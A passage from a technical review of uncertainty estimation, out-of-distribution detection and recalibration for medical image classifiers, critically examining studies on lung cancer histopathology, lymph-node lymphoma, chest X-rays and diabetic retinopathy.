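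Xing and colleagues attribute the rivals' lower Brier scores to overconfidence. This explanation is hard to accept because the Brier score penalises overconfident errors, and their own ablation is evidence against it. Replacing the evidential combination with a simple one improved the Brier score from 0.303 to 0.212 but lowered the C-index from 0.684 to 0.531. The evidential combination thus helped to order patients by risk but made the probabilities worse. Xing and colleagues also did not test whether u was higher for patients whose survival the model got wrong, which a clinician would need to know before relying on u.

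## Tissue from organs and diseases the model was not trained on

A laboratory may run a lung cancer model on a tumour from elsewhere in the body, by mistake or because nobody yet knows where the tumour began. If the tumour belongs to one of the model's classes, such as squamous cell carcinoma, the model can still be right, and its uncertainty only needs to be high when it is wrong. If the tumour is outside those classes, as a melanoma is, any answer the model gives will be wrong, so its uncertainty should always be high. Published results are much better for classes the model was trained on, seen in new organs, than for classes it was not trained on.

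### A lung cancer classifier that can withhold its answer

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from lung squamous cell carcinoma, two cancers that doctors treat differently. The 941 training slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection, with one slide per patient and an almost equal split between the two cancers.

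The method uses Monte Carlo dropout and two thresholds:

1. The network makes 30 predictions for each tile, from 0 (adenocarcinoma) to 1 (squamous). Their average is the tile's prediction, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.
2. The software discards every tile whose uncertainty reaches the tile threshold.
3. It averages the predictions of the remaining tiles to get the slide's prediction, and averages their uncertainties to get the slide's uncertainty.
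4. If the slide's uncertainty reaches the slide threshold, the software marks the answer as low-confidence, and the laboratory can withhold it.

Each threshold t is the value that maximises Youden's index:

J(t) = (share of wrong answers with uncertainty of at least t) + (share of right answers with uncertainty below t) − 1

A threshold that flags 80% of the wrong answers and keeps 70% of the right ones has a J of 0.5. J weights both percentages equally, although a wrong cancer diagnosis usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. For lung cancer, the review is straightforward because guidelines recommend two antibody stains when the ordinary stain leaves the type unclear.

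### Why the thresholds have to come from the training data

Dolezal and colleagues criticise several earlier studies for choosing uncertainty thresholds by hand when the researchers already knew how the uncertainties were distributed in the evaluation data. This is a form of data leakage. Information from the test cases gets into the method being tested, which makes the results look better than a hospital could achieve.

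Suppose that at the home hospital all right answers have an uncertainty below 0.05 and all wrong ones are above it. At another hospital, a different stain lowers every uncertainty by 0.03. A threshold of 0.05 now accepts the wrong answers that used to lie between 0.05 and 0.08. A researcher who has the correct diagnoses can move the threshold to 0.02 and report perfect separation, but a hospital just starting to use the model doesn't have those diagnoses. Using the test set's diagnoses to choose the threshold is a form of leakage, and it can mislead even without a domain shift. If the test set contains only ten mistakes, the best of several hundred possible thresholds will perform well partly by luck.

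To avoid this, Dolezal and colleagues used nested cross-validation. They held out a third of the slides for evaluation and divided the rest into five parts. They trained a network on four parts, found the best thresholds on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used once to find thresholds. They kept the lowest of the five tile thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds before evaluating on the held-out third. For tests on other collections, they also fixed every threshold on TCGA slides beforehand.

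The lymph-node studies mostly reported AUROC, which needs no threshold and so isn't affected by this leak. For the same reason, AUROC can't show whether a threshold chosen at one hospital still works at another.

### Lung cancer at other hospitals

The external tests used 416 patients from CPTAC, a multi-hospital collection, and 186 patients from Mayo Clinic. The table compares an ordinary network's results for all patients with the dropout network's results for patients whose predictions were high-confidence.

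| Test group | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, high-confidence | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 0.93 | 0.99 | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| Mayo Clinic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 94.1% | 100% |

About a quarter of the lung cancer predictions were low-confidence. The withheld CPTAC patients were harder to classify, since no network exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 on them. At Mayo Clinic, the network still had an AUROC of 0.94 on the withheld patients, so it could have classified many of them correctly.

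All the high-confidence answers at Mayo Clinic were correct, but they covered few enough patients that the true error rate could still be about 2%. Depending on the amount of training data, 71% to 95% of the patients there, or roughly 132 to 176 people, got a high-confidence answer.

Some of the improvement probably comes from discarding tiles rather than withholding predictions for patients. Dolezal and colleagues trained the network only on areas that pathologists had outlined as tumour, but at the external hospitals it processed the whole slide, including normal lung. The ordinary network averaged its meaningless predictions on normal tissue into the slide's prediction, while the dropout network could discard those that were uncertain. Two pathologists examined 36 low-confidence tiles that lay far from the boundary between the two cancers, and all 36 tiles looked benign. A separate program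 that finds the tumour first might give part of the same benefit.

The method also needs enough examples of both cancers. When one class was ten times as common as the other in training, the method's high-confidence predictions were no better than an ordinary network's. The cause may simply be a shortage of data, because even the largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer class.

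### The same two cancers in other organs

Dolezal and colleagues then gave the lung network TCGA slides of tumours from other organs. The tumours were 700 squamous cancers from the cervix, oesophagus, and head and neck, and 2,456 adenocarcinomas from eleven organs, including the breast, colon and prostate.

| Slides | Ordinary network, right | High-confidence share | Right among high-confidence |
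|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cancers | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinomas | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |

The method contributed little to the 99.8%, although it is the more impressive figure, because the ordinary network made only about ten mistakes on the squamous slides. The dropout network made one confident mistake and withheld 238 slides, nearly all of which the ordinary network would have classified correctly.

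The withheld slides were much better chosen for the adenocarcinomas. The ordinary network got about 580 adenocarcinoma slides wrong, while the dropout network made 70 confident mistakes and withheld its answer on 998. If the two networks tend to fail on the same slides, about half of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

Both networks labelled adenocarcinomas "squamous" far more often than they labelled squamous cancers "adenocarcinoma". A confident "squamous" was therefore less reliable than 99.8% suggests. Of the 531 slides from these two groups that got this answer, 461 (87%) were squamous. The 87% depends on the mix of cases, which here included more than three adenocarcinomas for every squamous cancer.

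The test slides in this experiment showed different organs from the training slides, but both sets came from TCGA. Hospitals often contributed samples of several kinds of cancer to TCGA, so some of the test slides probably came from the same laboratories and scanners as the training slides. Slides of other organs from external hospitals would be a harder test.

### Tumours that belong to neither class

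A further 4,015 TCGA slides showed tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cancer. The network gave low confidence for 3,153 of them (78.5%). It confidently but wrongly labelled the other 862 (21.5%), calling 412 "squamous" and 450 "adenocarcinoma". Across all 7,171 slides from other organs, including those that did show adenocarcinoma or squamous cancer, only 66% of the confident answers were right.

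A lung laboratory would see far fewer such tumours, but even a few could cause a large share of the confident mistakes. If 50 of every 1,000 slides showed a tumour of neither class, the network would give confident wrong answers on about 11 of them at the rates above. On the 950 ordinary lung cancers, it would withhold an answer for about a quarter and make about 18 confident mistakes on the rest. The unfamiliar tumours would be 5% of the slides but would cause more than a third of the confident mistakes.

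The uncertainty formula helps to explain why so many of these tumours get through. If a tile's 30 predictions have an average of μ, their standard deviation σ can't exceed a limit set by μ:

σ ≤ √(μ(1 − μ))

When the average prediction is 0.5, σ can be as high as 0.5, but when the average is 0.99, σ can't exceed 0.10. An extreme prediction therefore has fairly low uncertainty, whatever the tile shows. Dolezal and colleagues demonstrated the method's strength with artificial images halfway between the two lung cancers. At most 0.8% of slides made of these images got a confident answer. But a sarcoma or a melanoma need not look like such an image, so the network's prediction need not be close to 0.5.

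Another weakness is that the software averages a slide's uncertainty over only the tiles that passed the tile threshold. The network can be uncertain about 99% of an unfamiliar tumour and still return a confident answer based on the remaining 1%. Withholding the answer when too few tiles remain would guard against this.

### Lymphoma in lymph nodes

A network that looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes could realistically encounter lymphoma, a cancer that starts in immune cells, without having been trained on it. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained convolutional networks to separate breast cancer metastases from normal node tissue, then measured how well uncertainty flagged nodes containing lymphoma.

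The paper's own method, M-heads, gives one network ten output layers, or heads. The training loss corrects some heads more than others so that they specialise and can later disagree. M-heads needs only one run of the network per image, while an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout needs several runs.

| Method | AUROC for flagging lymphoma (interval) | False-positive rate when catching 95% (interval) |
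|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45.2% (25.1–65.4%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48.3% (26.9–68.2%) |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43.4% (24.0–62.5%) |
| M-heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 28.9% (12.0–46.2%) |

M-heads had the best averages, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily change in a new sample. Even M-heads would wrongly flag almost three in ten familiar cases, which is hard to justify for detecting a disease that a breast cancer service rarely sees.

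These results are still far better than those for squamous cancer in lymph nodes, which the same common methods barely flagged. A likely reason is that a squamous metastasis looks enough like other metastases for the network to classify it as tumour with high confidence, while lymphoma fits neither of its two classes well. The studies used different networks and test sets, so the comparison is only rough.

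Linmans and other co-workers returned to the problem in 2023 with a comparison of several uncertainty methods, which Mehrtens and colleagues describe as focused on foreign tissue in breast and prostate slides. The breast test again used lymphoma. In the prostate test, the foreign tissue was bowel, which can end up in a prostate biopsy because the two organs lie next to each other. (A test of conformal prediction used atypical prostate tissue.)

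Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, object to the prostate test. They argue that a piece of bowel does not necessarily change the diagnosis of the biopsy, so a detector should flag the image only if the network's answer is wrong. Otherwise, a high detection rate might just mean that pathologists have to review many correct answers. The objection is reasonable for bowel tissue, but a laboratory would want to know about lymphoma whatever the network's answer, because lymphoma is a disease in its own right.

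### Measuring distance from the training tissue

Distance-aware methods are designed to raise uncertainty as an image becomes less like the training images, even when the network puts it firmly in one class. The simplest ones leave a trained network as it is and use its features, the list of numbers h that it computes for a tile just before the logits. The software records the average features μₖ of each training class k, and a matrix Σ that describes how features usually vary around those averages. For a new tile, it then calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

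D(h) = minₖ √((h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ))

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the class average. If the feature averages 10 for adenocarcinoma with a standard deviation of 2, a tile with the value 16 has a distance of 3. Another version, k-nearest neighbours, uses the distance to the kth closest training tile instead of the distance to a class average.

Such distances can reveal a melanoma only if its features differ from those of the training cancers. Training a network to separate two lung cancers does not require it to preserve that difference, so it may give a melanoma the same features as a squamous cancer. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which changes the network in two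 places.

The first change, spectral normalisation, limits how strongly each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1, then

(1 − α) × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α) × ‖x − x′‖

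With α = 0.1, ten such blocks preserve at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the distance between two inputs. Different images therefore can't end up with identical features. (Real networks also contain layers that shrink the image, so in practice this guarantee is only approximate.)

The other change replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain the further a point lies from its training data. It measures the similarity between two tiles as

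s = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their features and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. In the simplest case, with one training tile and no noise, the variance of the logit for a new tile is 1 − s². This is 0 for an identical tile, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The full model compares the new tile with all the training tiles at once, through an approximation that avoids storing them. It then shrinks the logits where the variance is high, which lowers the softmax confidence.

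Liu and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional toy data. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty only near the boundary between classes, and low uncertainty far from any training point. Adding a Gaussian process layer to an ordinary network didn't fully solve the problem, because the earlier layers could still discard the relevant differences. With both changes, a 12-layer network gave high uncertainty wherever there was no training data.

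However, a distance-aware network could assign more uncertainty to a harmless change in stain than to a new kind of tumour, because a darker stain changes every pixel while the tumour may change only the texture of the nuclei.

### Distance-aware methods on medical images

Goetz tested a distance-aware method on clinical pathology images in *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022). The method did better than Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. But all the methods lost accuracy and calibration on novel samples, and Goetz found that rejecting such samples with an uncertainty threshold had clear limits.

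Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained 18-layer convolutional networks on images of white blood cells or of amyloid plaques, protein deposits found in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. They then measured how well low softmax confidence flagged images from other collections. The table gives the AUROCs and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two image collections using the features of a standard network. A lower FID means the collections are more similar.

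| Training images | Unfamiliar images | FID | Ordinary network | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another source | 307 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Amyloid plaques | 351 | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Bowel tissue | 378 | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 380 | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Plaques | Plaques, another source | 57 | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
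| Plaques | Bowel tissue | 222 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
| Plaques | Blood cells | 312 | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.856 |
| Plaques | Heart tissue | 323 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

The ordinary blood-cell network tended to be more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, so its AUROC for telling them apart is below 0.5. SNGP corrected this completely, with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar images and little extra computing time. The improvement is large, but a laboratory is unlikely to confuse a heart section with a blood smear in practice.

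The two rows with the same task from another source are closer to what a hospital would face. SNGP flagged the other laboratory's blood cells almost perfectly but did slightly worse than chance on the other plaques (AUROC 0.448). This may be because the two plaque collections are much more alike, as measured by FID, than the two blood-cell collections. Failing to flag the new plaques would be harmless if the network classified them correctly, but Meleti and Nirschl report accuracy and calibration only on familiar images.

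They also did not compare SNGP with simpler distance scores. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, reports that the method's softmax confidence detected random noise with an AUROC of 0.999 and texture images with 0.959. It also notes that Mahalanobis distance in an ordinary network did well on such simple data. Laboratories might therefore get some of the benefit without retraining their models.

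### Held-out tissue types

Oh and colleagues removed classes from a dataset before training, then tested whether the detector could find them. This is a harder test because the removed classes resemble the remaining ones in stain and scanner. Each training run left out two of the eight kinds of benign and malignant breast tumour in BreakHis, or three of the nine kinds of bowel tissue in NCT-CRC.

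They also altered the familiar test images with blur, colour changes and other faults, and measured how well each score ranked the network's mistakes. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 100% if all mistakes come before all right answers and 0% if the order is no better than random. These are the results for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network:

| Score | New breast tumours, AUROC | New bowel tissues, AUROC | Mistakes, breast | Mistakes, bowel |
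|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.784 | 0.862 | 46% | 64% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.836 | 0.928 | 27% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.746 | 0.927 | 32% | 51% |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.851 | 0.928 | 30% | 41% |
| Ensemble of four, predictive entropy | 0.828 | 0.894 | 48% | 62% |
| Ensemble of four, mutual information | 0.828 | 0.859 | 37% | 52% |

Mahalanobis distance was better than softmax confidence at finding new classes but much worse at finding mistakes. Oh and colleagues suggest that features contain the information needed to recognise a new class, while mistakes are easier to detect close to the network's final output. When a network confuses two familiar classes, the tile is often an ordinary one near the boundary between them, so it is close to the training data.

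A laboratory could therefore use two scores, one to flag strange tissue and one to flag doubtful answers. Oh and colleagues found that ViM and softmax confidence together performed about as well as the ensemble or better, while needing only one network. But no score was best in every test. With ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence on the new bowel tissues (0.781 against 0.825). A laboratory would have to test the scores on its own model, preferably with real slides from other hospitals, since these altered images were made by computer.

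These tests score individual images. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* (Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of unseen tissue and artefacts for models that learn from whole-slide labels, which is closer to how many current pathology models work.

### Why some results look reassuring and others do not

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of classes. Squamous cancer is one of the lung network's two classes, so the network can recognise it in the cervix. The lymph-node networks also usually labelled squamous cancer correctly, as tumour, but in an out-of-distribution test every confident prediction on it counts as a failure.

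The share of withheld cases matters just as much. Dolezal and colleagues' network withheld about 25% of lung cancers, 39% of the same two cancers in other organs and 78.5% of tumours of neither class. We can compare these figures with the lymphoma results if we assume that the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Withholding 78.5% of unfamiliar tumours and 25% of lung cancers then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, close to what Linmans and colleagues found for a single network and an ensemble. On the same assumption, the lung network would have to withhold about 57% of lung cancers to catch 95% of the unfamiliar tumours. The lung study thus looks more encouraging mainly because its threshold lets more unfamiliar tumours through.

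New tissue also tends to be easier to detect when it looks very different from the training tissue, although people can misjudge how different it is to a network. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* (2026) tested a network trained on CT images of organs. The network's epistemic uncertainty flagged skin photographs with an AUROC of 0.978, but microscope images of tissue with an AUROC of only 0.733. CT scans and stained tissue normally look very different, but the researchers had shrunk every image to 28 by 28 grey pixels, which removed much of the visible difference.

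Slides from a new hospital can also contain diseases the model was not trained on. *SOoD*, a paper on bowel tissue, argues that a practical detector has to handle unseen tissue types and changes in image appearance at the same time. The main tests above mostly separate the two. Dolezal and colleagues took their unfamiliar tumours from the same collection as their training slides, and Oh and colleagues took their held-out classes from the same datasets. At an external hospital, a darker stain could raise the uncertainty of every familiar slide and hide the few unfamiliar tumours, or it could lower the uncertainty of the tumours. A change that affects every slide may be easier to detect from a whole batch than from a single case.

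## Recalibration fitted at one site and tested at another

A developer who finds a model overconfident or underconfident can correct this before any hospital uses it. The usual correction is temperature scaling, fitted on labelled images from the home hospital and supplied to buyers with the model. Chest X-rays and retinal photographs are good for testing whether the correction still helps at other hospitals, because hospitals in several countries have released large collections that cover the same diseases.

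### From Stanford to Boston

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two convolutional networks, a 50-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). They trained the networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on 202 X-rays from Stanford and about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection.

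In Boston, the ResNet's AUROC fell by about 0.08 for each disease, while the DenseNet's fell by 0.07 for effusion and 0.125 for pneumothorax. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each network and disease on the 202 Stanford images and applied it unchanged in Boston.

| Network and disease | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
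|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

The correction barely changed the ECE but made the networks more confident in their wrong answers in all four settings. This rise in confidence, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a safety problem that the ECE does not show, follows directly from the temperatures. For a single disease, the network outputs one logit, which is zero when the probability is 0.5. A temperature T below 1 moves every logit further from zero, so the answer stays the same and its confidence rises, whether it is right or wrong. At T = 0.746, for example, a confidence of 0.72 becomes 0.78. All four temperatures fitted on the Stanford images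 were below 1, so confidence in wrong answers had to rise in all four settings. Any temperature above 1 would have lowered it, but would also have lowered confidence in right answers. At a temperature of 100, both would be close to 0.5 and the model would be useless.

Confidence needed to be raised on the Stanford images but not on the Boston images. The Brier score, which penalises both unjustified confidence and unjustified doubt, got slightly worse in three of the four settings and stayed the same in the fourth. The largest change was 0.005, so the correction did little harm by this measure. But it went in the wrong direction, and a developer with only Stanford images could not have known that.

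The temperatures were also fitted on only 202 images, which would include about seven cases of pneumothorax at the 3.5% frequency Zhang and colleagues report for CheXpert. They used the same images to choose which version of each network to keep and to measure performance at home, which probably makes the home results look too good. They could have avoided both problems by setting aside a few thousand of the training images. Some of the losses in performance are also uncertain because the test set is so small. The ResNet's home AUROC for pneumothorax has a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.99, which includes its Boston result of 0.836. The losses on effusion are better established, because the home and Boston intervals don't overlap.

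Some of the answers scored as wrong may have been correct. A program extracted the Boston labels from radiologists' reports, and Zhang and colleagues counted a disease as absent if the report didn't mention it. A network that correctly detected a small effusion with high confidence would be marked wrong if the radiologist had left it out of the report.

### Two diseases and two opposite results

The ResNet's uncorrected calibration was worse in Boston than at Stanford for effusion (ECE 0.181 versus 0.100) but better for pneumothorax (0.022 versus 0.080). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the higher prevalence of pneumothorax in Boston (5.9%) happened to offset an error in the network's confidence. The small Stanford test set may also have contributed to the apparent improvement, since an ECE from 202 images would be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

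On pneumothorax in Boston, the ResNet had a low ECE of 0.022, but its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.83. The ECE is an average over all the X-rays, and it is low because most of them show no pneumothorax and the network is confidently right about those. A hospital that cares mainly about missed cases would learn little from the overall ECE.

Calibration also varied within the Boston collection. In most settings, the ECE was worse on the 149 X-rays with no findings apart from the two target diseases than on the others. These images were simpler, but they were less like the training data, because most of the diseased X-rays from Stanford showed other findings as well.

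Zhang and colleagues used heat maps to investigate why the DenseNet lost more on pneumothorax than the ResNet. The maps mark the regions of an X-ray that contributed most to a prediction. The marked region was the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases that the DenseNet confidently and correctly called pneumothorax, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suspect that many of the Stanford cases arose when doctors inserted a catheter on the right side, and that the network therefore learned the usual location of the air rather than its appearance.

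If that is correct, the DenseNet used a shortcut that produces confident errors at any hospital with a different mix of cases. Temperature scaling would not move these errors up the review queue. The evidence is weak, though, because Zhang and colleagues did not check how many of the 18 patients really had air in the upper right lung, which would make it the correct region for the network to use. The confidence intervals for the two networks' AUROCs also overlap at both hospitals, so the difference that the heat maps are meant to explain may be due to chance.

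### Errors that no temperature can correct

Temperature scaling left the ResNet's ECE for effusion at 0.181, perhaps because the probabilities were generally too high or too low. For example, if a group of X-rays gets an effusion probability of 0.5 but only 30% of them show an effusion, temperature scaling can't correct the error. It divides the logit by the temperature, and the logit of 0.5 is zero, so the probability stays at 0.5.

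The labels could have caused such an error. Zhang and colleagues counted "uncertain" effusions as present in training, which would teach the network to give higher probabilities, but left uncertain cases out of the Boston test. They don't report whether the Boston probabilities were too high, so this is only a possible explanation.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found signs of the same kind of error in networks trained on one public X-ray collection and tested on others. AUROC fell much less than measures that depend on a threshold. The networks typically still found most diseased patients but wrongly flagged more healthy ones, which the study attributes to miscalibration between institutions.

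The error can also go the other way. A ResNet trained on another American collection, ChestX-ray14, detected only 0.1% of the positive cases in MIMIC-CXR but correctly classified 99.9% of the negative ones. With a threshold of 0.5, changing the temperature could not change any of these classifications. Adding a constant to the logits, as Godau and colleagues did, could change them, but the right constant depends on the new hospital, so developers can't find it using only images from their own site.

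### Fitting the temperature on unrelated photographs

Roschewitz and colleagues used the same two X-ray collections in their 2025 study, but a much larger tuning set. They held out 23,086 Stanford images for tuning and tested on 25,000 from Boston. The task was simpler, since the networks only had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The study also used retinal photographs from the United States, France and India, and lymph-node tiles from five hospitals.

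For single networks, the most reliable correction was to add photographs of textures, such as fabric and stone, to the tuning set. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph for every ten images in the set, gave each a label split equally between the classes, and then fitted the temperature as usual. Across all eight tasks, correction methods gave better calibration on shifted images with these photographs than without them, even though textures look nothing like an X-ray.

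An example shows why this might work. Suppose a network answers 100 home images with a confidence of 0.88 and gets 88 right, so the best temperature is 1. If we add ten texture photographs that also get a confidence of 0.88, their split labels count as half right, and accuracy over the whole set falls to 93/110, or 0.845. The best temperature rises to about 1.17, which lowers every confidence to 0.845. The network is then underconfident by 0.035 on home images, but at a hospital where it is right on only 80% of images, its overconfidence drops from 0.08 to 0.045.

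The photographs therefore make the network less confident everywhere, and they don't need to contain any information about the new hospital. This correction helps if the network is overconfident after the move and does harm otherwise, which also explains why it often worsened calibration at the original hospital. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it would have raised temperatures that were too low for Boston, though nobody has tested it on their networks.

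Changes to training can have a similar effect. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, here 0.975 and 0.025 for two-class tasks. Entropy regularisation encourages the network to spread its probability more evenly. Among networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. Either method alone was less consistent. Once a correction had been fitted after training, the choice of training method made little difference.

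For ensembles, fitting a temperature to each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images than fitting one temperature to the average, though the second approach was often better on images from the home site. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree, and a temperature fitted afterwards on home images reverses this. The texture photographs often made ensembles worse, including on retinal images, mammograms and lymph-node tiles, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

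These results support generally preferring methods that lean towards caution, but a hospital can't work out from them how much caution it needs. Roschewitz and colleagues also measured only calibration, not whether the uncertain answers were the wrong ones.

### From the United States to India

Retinal photographs show how differently calibration and the ranking of errors can respond to the same move. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained 50-layer convolutional networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The networks had to decide whether the disease was severe enough for referral to an eye specialist. The 35,126 training images came from the American collection EyePACS. The external test used 2,929 images from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients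 and cameras. (*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) had already used the same two collections.)

Band and colleagues compared six kinds of single network and an ensemble of three networks for each kind, making 12 methods in all. All 12 had a higher AUROC for diagnosis in India than in the United States, but accuracy fell for every method and the ECE rose for 11 of them. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would miss both problems.

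Band and colleagues also tested abstention by removing the half of the images with the highest uncertainty. In India, this lowered the AUROC on the remaining images for nine of the 12 methods. They conclude that the uncertainty of most methods was "no better than random referral" there. This is too harsh for some methods, because accuracy on the remaining images rose for all 12, and random referral would have left it unchanged. The AUROC can fall even when errors become rarer, because removing the uncertain images changes the mix of patients.

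We can use the published accuracies to calculate what share of each method's errors fell in the more uncertain half of the images. Referring half the images at random would catch 50% of the errors on average.

| Method | ECE, US | ECE, India | Errors caught, US | Errors caught, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.13 | 82% | 55% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.03 | 0.09 | 86% | 55% |
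| Dropout ensemble | 0.02 | 0.09 | 87% | 52% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.06 | 0.08 | 86% | 70% |
| Variational ensemble | 0.06 | 0.06 | 81% | 76% |

The dropout ensemble had the best accuracy, the lowest ECE and the best error detection in the United States, but in India its uncertainty was barely better than chance at finding errors. The variational ensemble was unremarkable in the United States but performed almost as well in India. It is also the only clear case here in which ECE did not get worse. A developer would have had little reason to choose it, because it was not the most accurate method in either country.

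The networks' average uncertainty also did not reveal the change of site. Ten of the 12 methods tended to give the Indian images lower uncertainty than the American ones, even though the networks made more errors on the Indian images. The exceptions were the single variational network and its ensemble, but their uncertainty barely distinguished the two countries' images.

In a second experiment, Band and colleagues changed the severity of the disease instead of the country. They trained the networks on American images without severe retinopathy, then tested them on severe cases from the same collection. The single network's ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.23, compared with 0.13 in India. Yet the half of the severe cases with the highest uncertainty contained 87% of its errors. A hospital that used only the ECE would have trusted this network more in India, although its uncertainty estimates were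 much less useful there for deciding which patients a specialist should check.

### Does the best method at home stay the best?

Developers can't try every correction at every future hospital, so they usually pick the one with the lowest ECE at the development site. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on eight vision-language models. These models learn from images paired with text and classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each class. Sharifdeen and colleagues adapted them to medical tasks using 16 labelled images per class, tuning only a numerical representation of the descriptions' wording.

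They compared seven settings: no correction, temperature scaling, and five methods that change the training or limit the logits. For each model, they ranked the seven by ECE on the home collection and again on an external one. Of the 30 comparisons, 24 used retinal photographs, four used tissue images and two used chest X-rays. The table gives the results for one version of CLIP, tuned on the French retinal collection Messidor and tested on the Indian images.

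| Setting | ECE, France | ECE, India |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.053 | 0.417 |
| Margin-based label smoothing | 0.053 | 0.418 |
| Penalty for confidence that differs from accuracy | 0.060 | 0.226 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.070 | 0.292 |
| Label smoothing | 0.092 | 0.309 |
| Penalty for logits outside the original model's range | 0.148 | 0.232 |
| Logits rescaled to the original model's range | 0.269 | 0.082 |

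The worst setting in France was the best in India. Kendall's rank correlation summarises how far two such rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs)

Seven settings make 21 pairs. Here, five pairs keep their order and 16 reverse it, so τ is −0.52. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Across the 30 comparisons, τ averaged −0.06. It was negative in 17 and positive in 13, and none of the positive values was statistically significant.

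The lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself. With only seven settings, 18 of the 21 pairs must agree (a τ of 0.71) for a two-sided test to reach the 5% level, so a moderate relation would usually go undetected. The average over all 30 comparisons is more informative, because a strong relation should have pushed it well above zero. But the comparisons overlap, since each model's home ranking on retinal images was used three times.

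Rankings also exaggerate small differences. The first two settings in the table differ by only 0.0002 at the home site, but that pair counts as much as the first and last settings, which differ by more than 0.2. The data may also contain mistakes, because for one of the seven settings there are two pairs of models in which both models have identical published accuracy and ECE on all four retinal collections, which is very unlikely by chance.

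More importantly, many of the models hardly worked on the external images. Without correction, the CLIP model above was right on only 41% of the American photographs, while answering "no retinopathy" every time would have scored about 74%. When accuracy falls this far, a setting can get a low ECE simply because its confidence was far too low at the home site. The last setting in the table was right on 58% of the French images, with an ECE of 0.269. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 31%. Its accuracy on the Indian images fell to 31%, so the same low confidence would look well calibrated there.

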